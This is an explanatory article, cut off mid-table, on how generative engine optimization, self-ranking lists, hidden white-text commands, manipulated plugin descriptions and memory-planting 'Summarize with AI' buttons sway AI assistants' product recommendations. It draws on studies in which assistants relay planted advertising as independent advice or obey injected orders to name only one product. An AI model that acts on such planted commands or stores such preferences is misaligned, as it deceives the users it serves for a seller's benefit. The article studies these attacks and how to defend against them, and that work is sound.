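# Planted web content that sways the product recommendations and search answers of AI assistants

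## How an assistant turns web pages into a recommendation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft Copilot answer many shopping questions by searching the web, reading part of the results and writing a recommendation based on them. Any seller can write pages that appear in those results. Planted text is text that someone puts on a web page or product listing to change what assistants say or buy. It ranges from flattering copy on a seller's own site to invented reviews and hidden commands. Marketers call the wider practice of influencing assistants' answers generative engine optimization (GEO), which also includes honest work.

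AI search answers reach a large audience. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Free Press Journal, 2026), but it has not explained how it compared the two.

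Shopping is a smaller part of this. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans said they did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. About 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals, and 14% to look for gift ideas.

Shoppers who arrive through an assistant spend more, however. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, and that each brought in 103% more revenue than a visit from elsewhere, up from 35% more the year before. Part of the gap is probably selection, since people who click through from a recommendation have often half decided already. But Adobe counts only clicks, so it misses anyone who takes the recommendation and buys through another browser tab or Amazon's app. The search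 consultant Aleyda Solis made that point in a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by PPC Land (2026). The investigation found that a growing number of businesses pay substantial sums to influence what chatbots recommend.

### From question to answer

When a user asks "which coffee machine should I buy?", an assistant may answer from what its model learned in training, but for a shopping question it is more likely to search the web. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real ChatGPT prompts and found web searches for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and comes from a vendor of AI-visibility services, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

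When the assistant does search, its backend model (the language model inside it) usually turns the question into several queries instead of searching for the user's own words. Google calls this "query fan-out". In its example, the model might turn a question about a weedy lawn into "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The coffee question could become "best espresso machine under $300", "pod or bean-to-cup" and "most reliable coffee machine brands". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may also include the user's approximate location in a query, or a preference stored from earlier conversations.

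The user writes the question and the model writes the first queries, without input from any seller. Sellers could influence later queries, because ChatGPT reviews the initial results and may then send more specific searches. In OpenAI's example, a question about drugs for a particular cancer target leads to a follow-up search for "CHS-114", a name that the user never typed and that presumably came from the first results. Similarly, a brand name in an early result for coffee machines could become a search term in the second round.

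The queries go to a search index, a stored and ranked copy of part of the web. The index and the backend model are separate and can belong to different firms. Microsoft's Copilot uses Microsoft's own index, Bing, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that ChatGPT may also send queries to Bing. OpenAI also has its own index and buys data from licensed providers, according to the statement that PPC Land reported. So two assistants with different models can use the same index, and changing the model does not change which pages the index holds.

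The operator of the index ranks pages that other people have written. Google's AI features use the company's ordinary search ranking to pick pages, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet, the short extract under each search result. The site owner supplies the page's title, its text and usually a "meta description", a one- or two-sentence summary meant for search results. Any account holder can add text to a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article.

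The amount of each page that reaches the model varies considerably. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a retriever that fetches candidates, a reranker that reorders them by relevance, and a generator that writes the answer from the top few. In many cases the generator gets only snippets. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report. These agents received snippets of about 25 words for Reddit pages, because Reddit blocks their simple page requests. Even when they were given full threads through an archive, the agents used only part of the text. One cut the combined text to 1,000 words per research turn, and another cut it to 4,000. The third split pages into chunks of roughly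 1,000 characters and kept the three that best matched each section of its report.

These cuts affect how much of what the model reads is planted text. A 13-word sentence added to a 25-word snippet makes up about a third of what the model reads from that page. In a full Reddit thread, the planted passages that Zhang and colleagues tested were at most 4% of the text and appeared among other users' comments. The assistant's developer controls the cutting, and the seller can only try to write something that will be kept.

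Finally, the model compares the retrieved extracts and writes the answer. It works from a single stretch of text, called the context window, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the extracts, one after another. The developer, the user and many strangers on the web have therefore all written parts of the text the model works from.

### Why the model cannot sort the text by purpose

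Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of computer memory that holds either code, which the machine may run but not overwrite, or data, which it may overwrite but not run. If an outsider sends the program a file full of commands, the machine treats the file as data and does not run them.

A language model has no such partition. Developers put markers around retrieved text and label it as untrusted, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The label and the retrieved text are both ordinary language in the same context window, and the model has only learned, with varying success, to treat them differently. When a model obeys a command in a web page, engineers call the failure prompt injection.

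*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that forbidding retrieved text from affecting the model's behaviour would also forbid ordinary question answering. The coffee-machine answer ought to depend on the reviews. The designer has to let the text change which machine the model recommends but not how it goes about recommending, and nobody has a method that guarantees this.

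Advertising would remain a difficulty even if somebody solved that problem. "The quietest grinder in its class" might be a test result, a manufacturer's boast or a paid comment. The difference lies in who wrote the sentence and why, and a snippet seldom includes that information. The model can go by the web address, the style and whether other sources agree, but a determined seller has some influence over each of these.

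People face the same difficulty when they use a list of links, but they have more information. A conventional results page shows titles, addresses and snippets, so the user can see that one result is the manufacturer's shop, another a magazine test and a third a forum. But *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) draws on earlier research that found people rely heavily on the top results and often do not open the pages. Even so, a seller's claim on a results page appears under the seller's address, next to rivals' claims.

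An assistant combines those claims into a single account written in one voice. It usually provides links, but few people follow them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew analysis by Chapekis and Lieb, which found that users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

An assistant can change the meaning of a claim when it turns web content into a recommendation. In one simulated attack, Zhang and colleagues added an advertising sentence for Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, to the snippet of a Reddit page about food in Austin. The sentence urged readers to choose the restaurant and gave no reason beyond authentic cooking. The agent's report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", listed it alongside real and well-known restaurants, and linked to the Reddit page. The model had turned an advertiser's instruction into a recommendation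 from other people, though nobody had recommended the restaurant. A user who did not open the link had no way to notice.

### Exposure, citation, mention and endorsement

Planted text can get through some of the stages between web page and recommendation and then fail, so it helps to name the stages. In an invented example, the maker of an espresso machine called the Brewline 4 posts a comment praising it in a Reddit thread about espresso machines.

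*Exposure* means that a search returns the thread and the comment reaches the model. The model may still ignore the thread and build its answer from three magazine tests. *Citation* means that the answer links to the page that holds the planted text. The answer may cite the thread for another commenter's remark about descaling and never name the Brewline. *Mention* means that the answer names the product or repeats the planted claim. An answer might list the Brewline as a cheap option with few independent reviews, then advise the user to buy something else. *Endorsement* means that the answer recommends the product to the user, which is the only outcome that gives the maker what it wanted.

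The order is not strict, since an answer can name the Brewline while linking only to other pages. But the outcomes differ greatly in practice. In one configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent cited the altered page in every run that returned it but named the promoted product in only about half of those runs. Studies in this field usually report an "attack success rate", the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, which may be any of these four outcomes or something else. Two attacks with the same 50% success rate therefore differ greatly in strength if one rate counts citations and the other counts endorsements.

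For mentions, the chance of success splits into two factors:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

If searches return the planted comment in 60% of runs, and the model names the Brewline in half of those runs, then the answer names the Brewline in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%, of all runs. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to measured ones. When Zhang and colleagues altered one page per topic, they recorded an exposure rate of 60.6% and an overall mention rate of 30.7% for the same agent.

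The first factor depends mostly on the search index and the second mostly on the backend model, so separating them shows where an attack is weak and where a defence might act. A test that gives the planted page directly to a model measures only the second factor, so it can produce an alarming result for a page that a real search would rarely return.

The formula holds only when no mention occurs without exposure. In full, the probability of a mention also includes the runs in which the text never arrived:

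Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention given no exposure)

For a made-up product, the last term is zero or nearly zero because the model has no other source for the name. Zhang and colleagues promoted fictional entities and saw no mentions without exposure. A real brand, however, may also appear in the model's training data or on other pages. If the Brewline were a real machine that assistants named 10% of the time without the planted comment, the overall rate would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The comment would have raised the rate by only 24 percentage points, so a seller who attributed the whole 34% to the campaign would be overstating its effect.

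Tannenbaum gives some idea of how large this leftover term can be. Across 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models, the tracked brand appeared in 2.8% and 3.8% of cases respectively when neither its name nor its website showed up in the visible search activity. In a separate set of repeated ChatGPT runs, established brands appeared far more often than their own websites did, even in answers with no citations. Tannenbaum could not tell whether these brands came from the model's training data or from sources that it retrieved but did not display.

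Outsiders have the same trouble measuring exposure in general, because they can see which pages a commercial assistant cites but not which pages it read. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), who run a company that sells such measurements, found in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that the source lists they captured behaved like text the engine generates with its answer and could not serve as a log of the pages it read. The firmest figures for exposure therefore come from open-source agents, where researchers can record every page that a search returns.

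Citations also change from one run to the next. Mehri and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT the same 100 questions in July 2026. When they compared two runs of a question on the same occasion, on average only about 30% of the websites cited in either run were cited in both. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether planted text is working. Even if three runs in a row don't cite a given page, the chance that the next run will cite it could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

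## Optimizing a page and manipulating an answer

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO). A "generative engine" combines a search engine with a language model that writes a cited answer, and GEO means changing a page to make it more visible in such answers. They wanted to help website owners, who lose visitors when an assistant answers a question directly and have little control over how it uses their pages.

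### The first measurements

On an ordinary results page, visibility is a matter of rank. An answer cites several pages in sentences of different lengths, so Aggarwal and colleagues counted words instead, and gave later sentences less weight:

Visibility of a page = Σ (words in s × e^(−position of s ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

The sum runs over every sentence s that cites the page. Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words each, and two of them cite the product page of the Brewline 4, the invented espresso machine. The page scores about 0.30 if those are the first two sentences and about 0.16 if they are the last two. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that those of all the pages cited in an answer add up to 100%.

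A page can score well on this measure even if the assistant recommends nothing. For example, an answer with three long sentences about the Brewline's leaking water tank, all citing one page, would give that page a high score.

The test set, GEO-bench, has 10,000 queries, and the researchers used 1,000 of them for the final test. Only about 10% of the queries are "transactional", the kind closest to shopping, and 80% are informational. For each query, the researchers took the text of Google's top five results, chose one page at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote an answer from all five pages. An unaltered page scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% an equal split among five pages would give.

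| Method | What the rewrite did | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Added quotations from credible sources | 27.2% | +41% |
| Statistics | Replaced qualitative remarks with figures | 25.2% | +31% |
| Fluency | Made the text read more smoothly | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cited sources | Added references | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | Added specialist vocabulary | 22.7% | +18% |
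| Simple language | Made the text easier to understand | 22.0% | +14% |
| Authoritative tone | Made the text more assertive | 21.3% | +10% |
| Unusual words | Added rare vocabulary | 20.5% | +6% |
| Keyword stuffing | Added words from the query | 17.7% | −8% |

On Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, adding quotations to a page raised its visibility by about 21% and adding statistics raised it by 9%, while keyword stuffing again lowered it. These results are from the assistants of 2023, and GPT-3.5-turbo is many generations old.

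The paper's own examples also show how easily such a rewrite can introduce invented facts. To a sentence about Swiss chocolate consumption, the rewriting model added that the figure came from a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. To a passage about robots at work, it added "a staggering 70% increase" over ten years, and visibility rose by 66%. Aggarwal and colleagues present these as gains made without substantial new information, but a survey and a growth rate are new information, and the examples include no evidence that either exists. If the model made them up, the gains show how much false evidence can raise a page's visibility. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which proposes a later GEO method, acknowledges that its techniques could be used to fabricate citations, so its rewriting prompts forbid invented quotations, sources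 and numbers.

### When a search must find the page first

*Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes how research has since moved from fixed style advice towards software that learns what an engine prefers and rewrites pages to match. Much of this research, like the original test, gave the altered page directly to the model and so assumed that the search would find it. Kim and colleagues objected that rewriting a page might make the search less likely to return it.

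Their test environment, SAGEO Arena, contains 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries in nine domains, including shopping. For each query, they ran the whole process and randomly picked one of the pages that reached the model. They rewrote that page without using the query, put it back in the index and ran the query again. They tried eight of the nine original methods, a combination of all eight, and AutoGEO, which applies rules learned from the behaviour of generative engines. The table gives averages over these ten methods and adds a "stage-aware" method that the researchers designed afterwards.

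| Part of the page rewritten | In the top 20 search results | Among the ten results given to the model | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, headings and metadata | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, stage-aware method | 75% | 80% | 58% |

So the large gains of 2023 did not reappear. Rewriting the body text, which is what most GEO research had studied, made pages slightly less likely to be cited. One study measured a share of words and the other measured whether a page was cited, but a 41% gain in the first measure should have come with some gain in the second.

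The fall from 100% to 84% is partly a result of the test's design. Every page started among the ten, so any reshuffling could only push pages out, and some of the loss in citations probably has the same cause. The small rise from rewriting titles and metadata is more convincing because it occurred despite this bias.

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the citation rate among pages that still reached the model. This is about 56% for body-text rewrites, compared with 50% for unaltered pages. Rewriting may well help a page once the model has it, but hurt it more at the search stage. Some of the rise surely comes from selection, since the pages that still reached the model were probably the stronger ones.

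Much of the loss in search comes from word choice. The default search in SAGEO Arena matches words, and one rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", which few people search for. When Kim and colleagues switched to a search that compares meanings, the average loss in the top 20 shrank from 9% to 2%. Their stage-aware method avoids the problem by putting names, numbers and key terms in the title and metadata, and the main claim at the start of the text.

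The methods did worst in shopping, the only domain where all ten reduced citations. The researchers suggest that product pages are already well organized for customers, and that an expert tone is a poor fit for a casual question about gift ideas. But *E-GEO* (2025), a test built on e-commerce queries, found that an automatic optimizer clearly beat fifteen hand-written rewriting recipes, and that its strategy also worked on other products and engines. Generic style advice probably does little for a seller, but tuning against actual engines may do more.

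### A trade in visibility

Companies pay for GEO despite these mixed results. *Global Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) Services Market 2026*, a report from the market-research vendor Global Info Research, estimates the market for these services at $1.14 billion in 2025. That figure depends on where one draws the line between GEO and ordinary search engine optimization (SEO), an industry that IMD's *Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)* (2025) values at $80 billion. If both figures are roughly right, the GEO services market was between 1% and 2% of the size of the SEO industry.

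Investors expect the business of tracking brands' visibility in AI assistants to grow. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, tracks how often assistants mention a brand and in what context. It raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its February valuation, according to *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* (Stanciuc, 2026).

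Some of this business is less reputable than measuring visibility. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a single operation that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms for user-generated content. They linked 1,985 accounts to it and inferred 466,357 paid placements. Across nine American and Chinese engines, the network accounted for between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share depends on how strictly pages are attributed to the network, but even the lower figure is a lot for one supplier.

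### Companies that rank themselves first

Much GEO can be done without a hidden network. A company can publish a list of the best products in its market on its own blog and rank itself first. In June 2026 The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* reported that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published at least 60 such lists, always with itself in first place. ClickUp, a project-management company, had nearly 300, and the design platform Figma had at least six.

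The reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront. ChatGPT named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings. This suggests that the rankings influenced the answer, but Shopify is among the best-known products of its type, and ChatGPT might have named it without them.

Lists suit assistants because someone who asks for the best product wants a ranking, and a list already contains one. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that ranked lists drew at least 35.7% of the citations that went to articles, guides and other content pages, and that engines reuse the same list for many prompts. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, examined 26,283 of ChatGPT's source URLs and found "best" lists to be the most prominent type of page. They made up almost 44% of the pages it classified, according to Stan Ventures.

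The *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, covers 18,084 questions about software on Google Search and five AI services. Between 34% and 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional, meaning they were published by a company that appeared on them. Of those, 87% put the publisher's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. The share of vendors' own lists ranged from 12% in some software categories to 76% in others. The practice is spread across many vendors, since the 20 most-cited received only 6% of the citations.

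Vendors' own lists affect recommendations much less than their number of citations would suggest. In *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, Rijo (2026) reported an analysis of 10,000 web addresses that AI answers had cited. Answers that cited a vendor's own list mentioned the vendor 39% of the time, compared with 19% otherwise. Recommendations rose only from 4% to 7%. Even these differences may overstate the lists' effect, because vendors strong enough to have their lists cited might be mentioned more often anyway.

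A self-promotional product list sometimes helps the publisher's competitors. After four months of tracking, Makosiewicz (2026) warned in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* that an assistant may cite a company's self-promotional page and then recommend a competitor. Ray (2026) argued in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now appears to separate the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. This could happen because a company's list of ten products describes nine rivals, and a model that discounts the company's praise of itself can still use those nine entries.

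### Four ways to draw the line

Deciding whether such a list counts as manipulation is harder than deciding whether it works. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that honest optimization and an outright attack have the same mathematical objective, which is to find the change to a text that raises its visibility most. The difference has to lie in which changes are acceptable, and four properties of a text could separate those from the rest.

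Falsehood is not a reliable test of manipulation. Many of the worst cases do involve it, such as an invented survey, but a copywriter who misreads a specification sheet and writes that the Brewline has a built-in grinder has manipulated nobody. A text can also mislead without containing a false sentence. "Best" is an opinion, so Shopify can rank itself first 60 times without making a claim that a fact-checker could refute.

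Whether human readers can see the text is not a reliable test of manipulation. The computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his website in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's assistant soon described him as one, according to Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*. This was manipulation, though harmless. But ordinary web pages also contain a lot of text that visitors never see, such as schema markup, which states facts about a page or product in a format that software can read. Search engines ask site owners to supply it. The self-ranking lists, meanwhile, are fully visible to readers.

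**The author conceals an interest.** A maker might ask a question on Reddit under one account and recommend its own product under another, which misleads readers because they don't know the maker wrote both posts. But a page can also deceive when the author's interest is obvious, as it would if the Brewline's maker printed an invented test score on its own product page. An author can also hide an interest without distorting anything, as when an engineer at the company anonymously gives a stranger correct advice on descaling.

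Whether a text addresses a machine does not reliably separate manipulation from optimization. Riedl's note addressed the machine by name, but schema markup is also written for machines, and people adapted to algorithms long before chatbots. Gillespie (2017) described how people who want an audience make themselves "algorithmically recognizable" in the hope that a search engine will amplify them. A fake review does not need to address a machine, because the same text can mislead both a shopper and a model.

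None of the four is both necessary and sufficient. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes that a page must pass several tests. Its facts and qualifications must stay true after the rewrite, and readers must be able to verify its statistics, reviews and references. It must inform the user and contain no hidden commands to the model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and not make up claims to disparage competitors. Failing any one test counts as manipulation. By this standard, schema markup is acceptable but Riedl's note is not. The Swiss chocolate rewrite also fails unless somebody can find the survey, even though it comes from the paper that founded the field.

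Whether a seller's list that ranks its own product counts as manipulation depends on disclosure. A list on Shopify's blog arguably discloses its origin at the top of the page. Most such lists disclose nothing more, and an assistant may leave even that information behind a link that few users open. Even if the seller writes a scrupulous disclosure, the assistant's answer could still mislead, and the fault would then lie partly with the assistant.

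### Repeating the shopper's own words

A seller can also guess how customers will phrase a question and put that phrase on a page. Digiday reported that Olly, a vitamin brand, is adding question-and-answer sections to its product pages for shoppers who arrive asking what to do about poor sleep. The sections explain the ingredients and how well they work. This is hard to object to if the explanations are true.

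Evan Bailyn's firm First Page Sage uses the same idea. According to PPC Land, it plants what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, usually its other clients' sites. If a hot tub maker wants to be the answer to "What's the best hot tub for sciatica?", putting the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on several company blogs can be enough. The phrase matches the wording of the question, as Olly's does, but it doesn't identify who did the rating, and it appears on sites that look unconnected to the seller.

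The matching itself helps a search find the page, as the "alimentary routines" example showed in reverse, but the evidence that it also influences the model's answer is weaker. Keyword stuffing lowered visibility in the 2023 test, which did not involve search. Kim and colleagues also had three models rewrite the same pages, and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, tended to write short texts packed with keywords. These often repeated the terms of the query without answering it. Llama's version ranked highest of the three in 42% of comparisons at the search stage but in only 7% at the answer stage. The gains from optimization also shrank when the researchers reworded the queries.

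So a page that repeats the words of a question probably needs something else to be recommended, whether a real answer or a claim such as "highest-rated". The repetition alone is a poor sign of manipulation, since any helpful page on sciatica and hot tubs would contain both terms.

### Ordinary marketing, or deception?

People in the trade mostly see this as what businesses have always done. A Figma spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company's lists help people understand what Figma does and how it compares with other tools. The search consultant Aleyda Solis complained that the Wall Street Journal's investigation had failed to distinguish brands that deserve to appear in an answer from brands that don't. This view has some merit, because an assistant that has never read a clear description of a good product will not recommend it, and the user is worse off. PPC Land reported that one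 founder closed an AI-visibility tool after concluding that there was no special technique to sell and that the brands that did well had good content, a strong reputation and real expertise.

Whether a product deserves to appear in an answer is an awkward standard, though. Every seller believes that its product does, and fake reviews deceive readers even when the product is good.

Critics consider the practice worse than advertising. As early as 2024, Schneier on Security described an "incipient industry of manipulating AI-generated material to serve clients' interests". Rand Fishkin, a well-known figure in search marketing, summed up the Ahrefs findings as a way to "spam your way into AI mentions", in a post that Stan Ventures reproduced. The critics' strongest argument is that shoppers can discount an advertisement because they know whose it is, but have no reason to discount the same claim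 when an assistant presents it as its own advice.

Three marketing researchers, Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan, used game theory to model a firm with a good or a bad product that can create favourable content to get an assistant's recommendation. According to CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*, allowing such content harms consumers if the bad products are very bad, but can help them if the bad products are merely mediocre, because it also brings good but little-known products to people's attention. Liao therefore thinks a complete ban may backfire, though firms lose standing if consumers catch them creating such content.

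The result depends on the assumption that the assistant only suggests products to consider and that many shoppers then check them elsewhere. That may be realistic for a hot tub, but someone who asks for a cheap kettle and buys the first one named has skipped the check through which, according to the model, shoppers learn the truth.

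## Commands hidden in pages and listings

The methods described so far try to make a product look good to a model comparing products. A seller can also try to give the model an order. For example, the maker of the Brewline 4 could add white text on a white background to its product page, telling any AI system to recommend the Brewline and leave out its rivals. Shoppers would see nothing unusual. If the model obeys, the seller has carried out a prompt injection.

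Hidden text can reach the model because software often converts a page to plain text before the model reads it. This step discards colours and font sizes, so white text on a white background looks like any other text. Sellers can also put text in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as the metadata or comments in the code.

### Why a model may obey

Instructions and retrieved pages share one context window, so the model has to infer who wrote what from position and style, and a seller can imitate the style. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested hidden commands on live assistants in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). One began with symbols that imitated the end of the search results and the start of a message from the developer, and continued with an instruction to mention only the advertised camera and keep the message secret.

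Persuasive text can change a recommendation while the model still does what the user asked, which is to compare machines and name a good one. If the Brewline's page falsely claims that the machine won an award, a model that treats the award as real will recommend the Brewline. When a model follows a hidden command, it stops comparing. A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would therefore still be misled by the false award.

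In practice, the two overlap. Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit orders worked best on search assistants, but sometimes it was enough to greet the assistant by name and praise the product. When a user asked for the best camera and the planted text used almost the same phrase, the attacker's camera was the only product in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. So repeating the shopper's own words could influence the answer as well as the search, at least with the models of 2024.

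### The first tests on live search assistants

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a command hidden in a web page could mislead Bing's assistant when the user had the page open beside it. Nestaas and colleagues tested an attack that is more useful to a seller because the user only has to run a search that returns the page. They put 50 dummy pages on their own website, advertising invented cameras, books and news outlets, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations.

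In one test, Bing could recommend either or both of two similar invented cameras. Without any commands, it recommended both every time. With a hidden command on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The favoured camera's rate was already 100% and could not rise, so the other camera's rate must have fallen to 40% or less.

A harder test compared invented cameras with models from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Without a command, Bing recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of cases. Adding a command in a line of invisible text raised that to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

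These figures depend on how the researchers phrased the questions. Their dummy pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers told the assistant to look for the products on the site they had set up. This kept the experiment from polluting real search results, but it also ensured that the assistant would see the planted text. The figures therefore measure only the effect of the text once it has reached the model. An unknown camera maker would first have to get its page into the search results.

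One small test avoided this problem. The researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. They then asked assistants about the laboratory without naming a site. Several repeated the claim, and Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. So a command can work even when the user doesn't direct the assistant to the page. But a laboratory's page ranks easily in searches for its name, whereas a page selling a new camera has to compete with pages for every other camera.

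Planted text can promote a product from a different page than the product's own. In another test, the researchers hid a command on one page telling Bing to cite a made-up newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, and ignore all other news sources. The command succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for commands on the promoted product's own page. It worked best when the page containing it came last in the search results, whereas ordinary search optimization aims for first place. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that held the command, so a seller who used this method could plausibly deny involvement.

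Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, which are outside services that an assistant can call, such as a news feed or a flight search. Each plugin's provider writes its description, and the model reads these descriptions to choose a plugin, much as a shopping agent chooses among product listings. The model was up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulated description as a comparable rival. In some cases, manipulation raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Simple praise, such as calling a plugin the best news source on the internet, was not enough, but wildly exaggerated claims worked even without an explicit instruction to choose the plugin.

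These results are for a single attacker and the assistants of early 2024. When sellers attacked at the same time, they lost recommendations overall. The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged it and began building further protections.

### How common hidden commands are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, because many came from harmless pages such as tutorials about prompt injection. This left 12,075 real commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

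Few of these commands are meant to sell anything. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 commands, including some from two further sources, and sorted them by purpose. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, for instance by making them output random numbers. Thousands of others told models not to reuse the site's content or were meant to expose automated visitors. About a tenth (1,521) were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and 1,040 of those, found on just 35 hosts, promoted content or products. One website repeated the same notice on 540 pages, describing each page as the authoritative source on its topic and telling models to trust no other.

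By comparison, Tang and colleagues estimate that the single Chinese operation they traced had placed hundreds of thousands of ordinary promotional articles. Hidden commands seem to be a very small part of the planted text on the web.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and the true number is certainly higher. Their method missed unfamiliar wordings, other languages and commands inside images, and it could also miss commands that a site shows only to AI visitors. They report that 99% of the commands they found tried to override the model's task, partly because they searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The search would probably have missed a page that greets an assistant by name and praises a product.

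The practice also appears to be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

About 87% of the commands were invisible to human visitors. Over half of them were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with a page. An assistant that reads only a snippet or the page's text would probably never receive these commands.

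Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the commands by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different command. They supplied each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. The small models obeyed most often when given plain text, in 8% of trials. Plain text lacks the signs in a page's original code that some of the text is hidden.

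These rates may understate the risk for shoppers. Many of the commands were absurd and clashed with the request for a summary. A command to favour one coffee machine fits easily into an answer about coffee machines, so a model might be more likely to follow it, though this experiment did not test this.

### Planting a preference in the assistant's memory

A command on a web page affects an answer only if the assistant retrieves that page. Some companies have tried to get a more lasting effect through the memory feature of many assistants, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones.

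In February, Microsoft (2026) described how companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this instruction, it will treat the company's advertising as the user's own preference, which may influence its answer weeks later when the user asks about a different product.

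Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, spread across more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security services. The most aggressive messages tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free software and website plugins now produce the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more citations from AI.

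Unlike the usual prompt injection, this command arrives as the user's own message, so a model that perfectly separated web pages from user instructions would still follow it. The stored preference may also affect which pages an assistant finds, because ChatGPT can include remembered preferences in its search queries. But each click reaches only one user, while a command on a popular page could reach everyone whose search returns it.

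Nobody outside the assistants' makers knows how often this succeeds. Microsoft did not publish a success rate and noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. Users can review their stored memories and delete suspicious ones, but someone who suspects nothing has little reason to check.

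### How well current models resist

AI companies now test their models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most detailed figures here come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The table shows the share of attack attempts in which the model carried out an injected instruction. The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the model reads and, in the browser test, what it does.

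| Setting | Attacks | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | Not tested |
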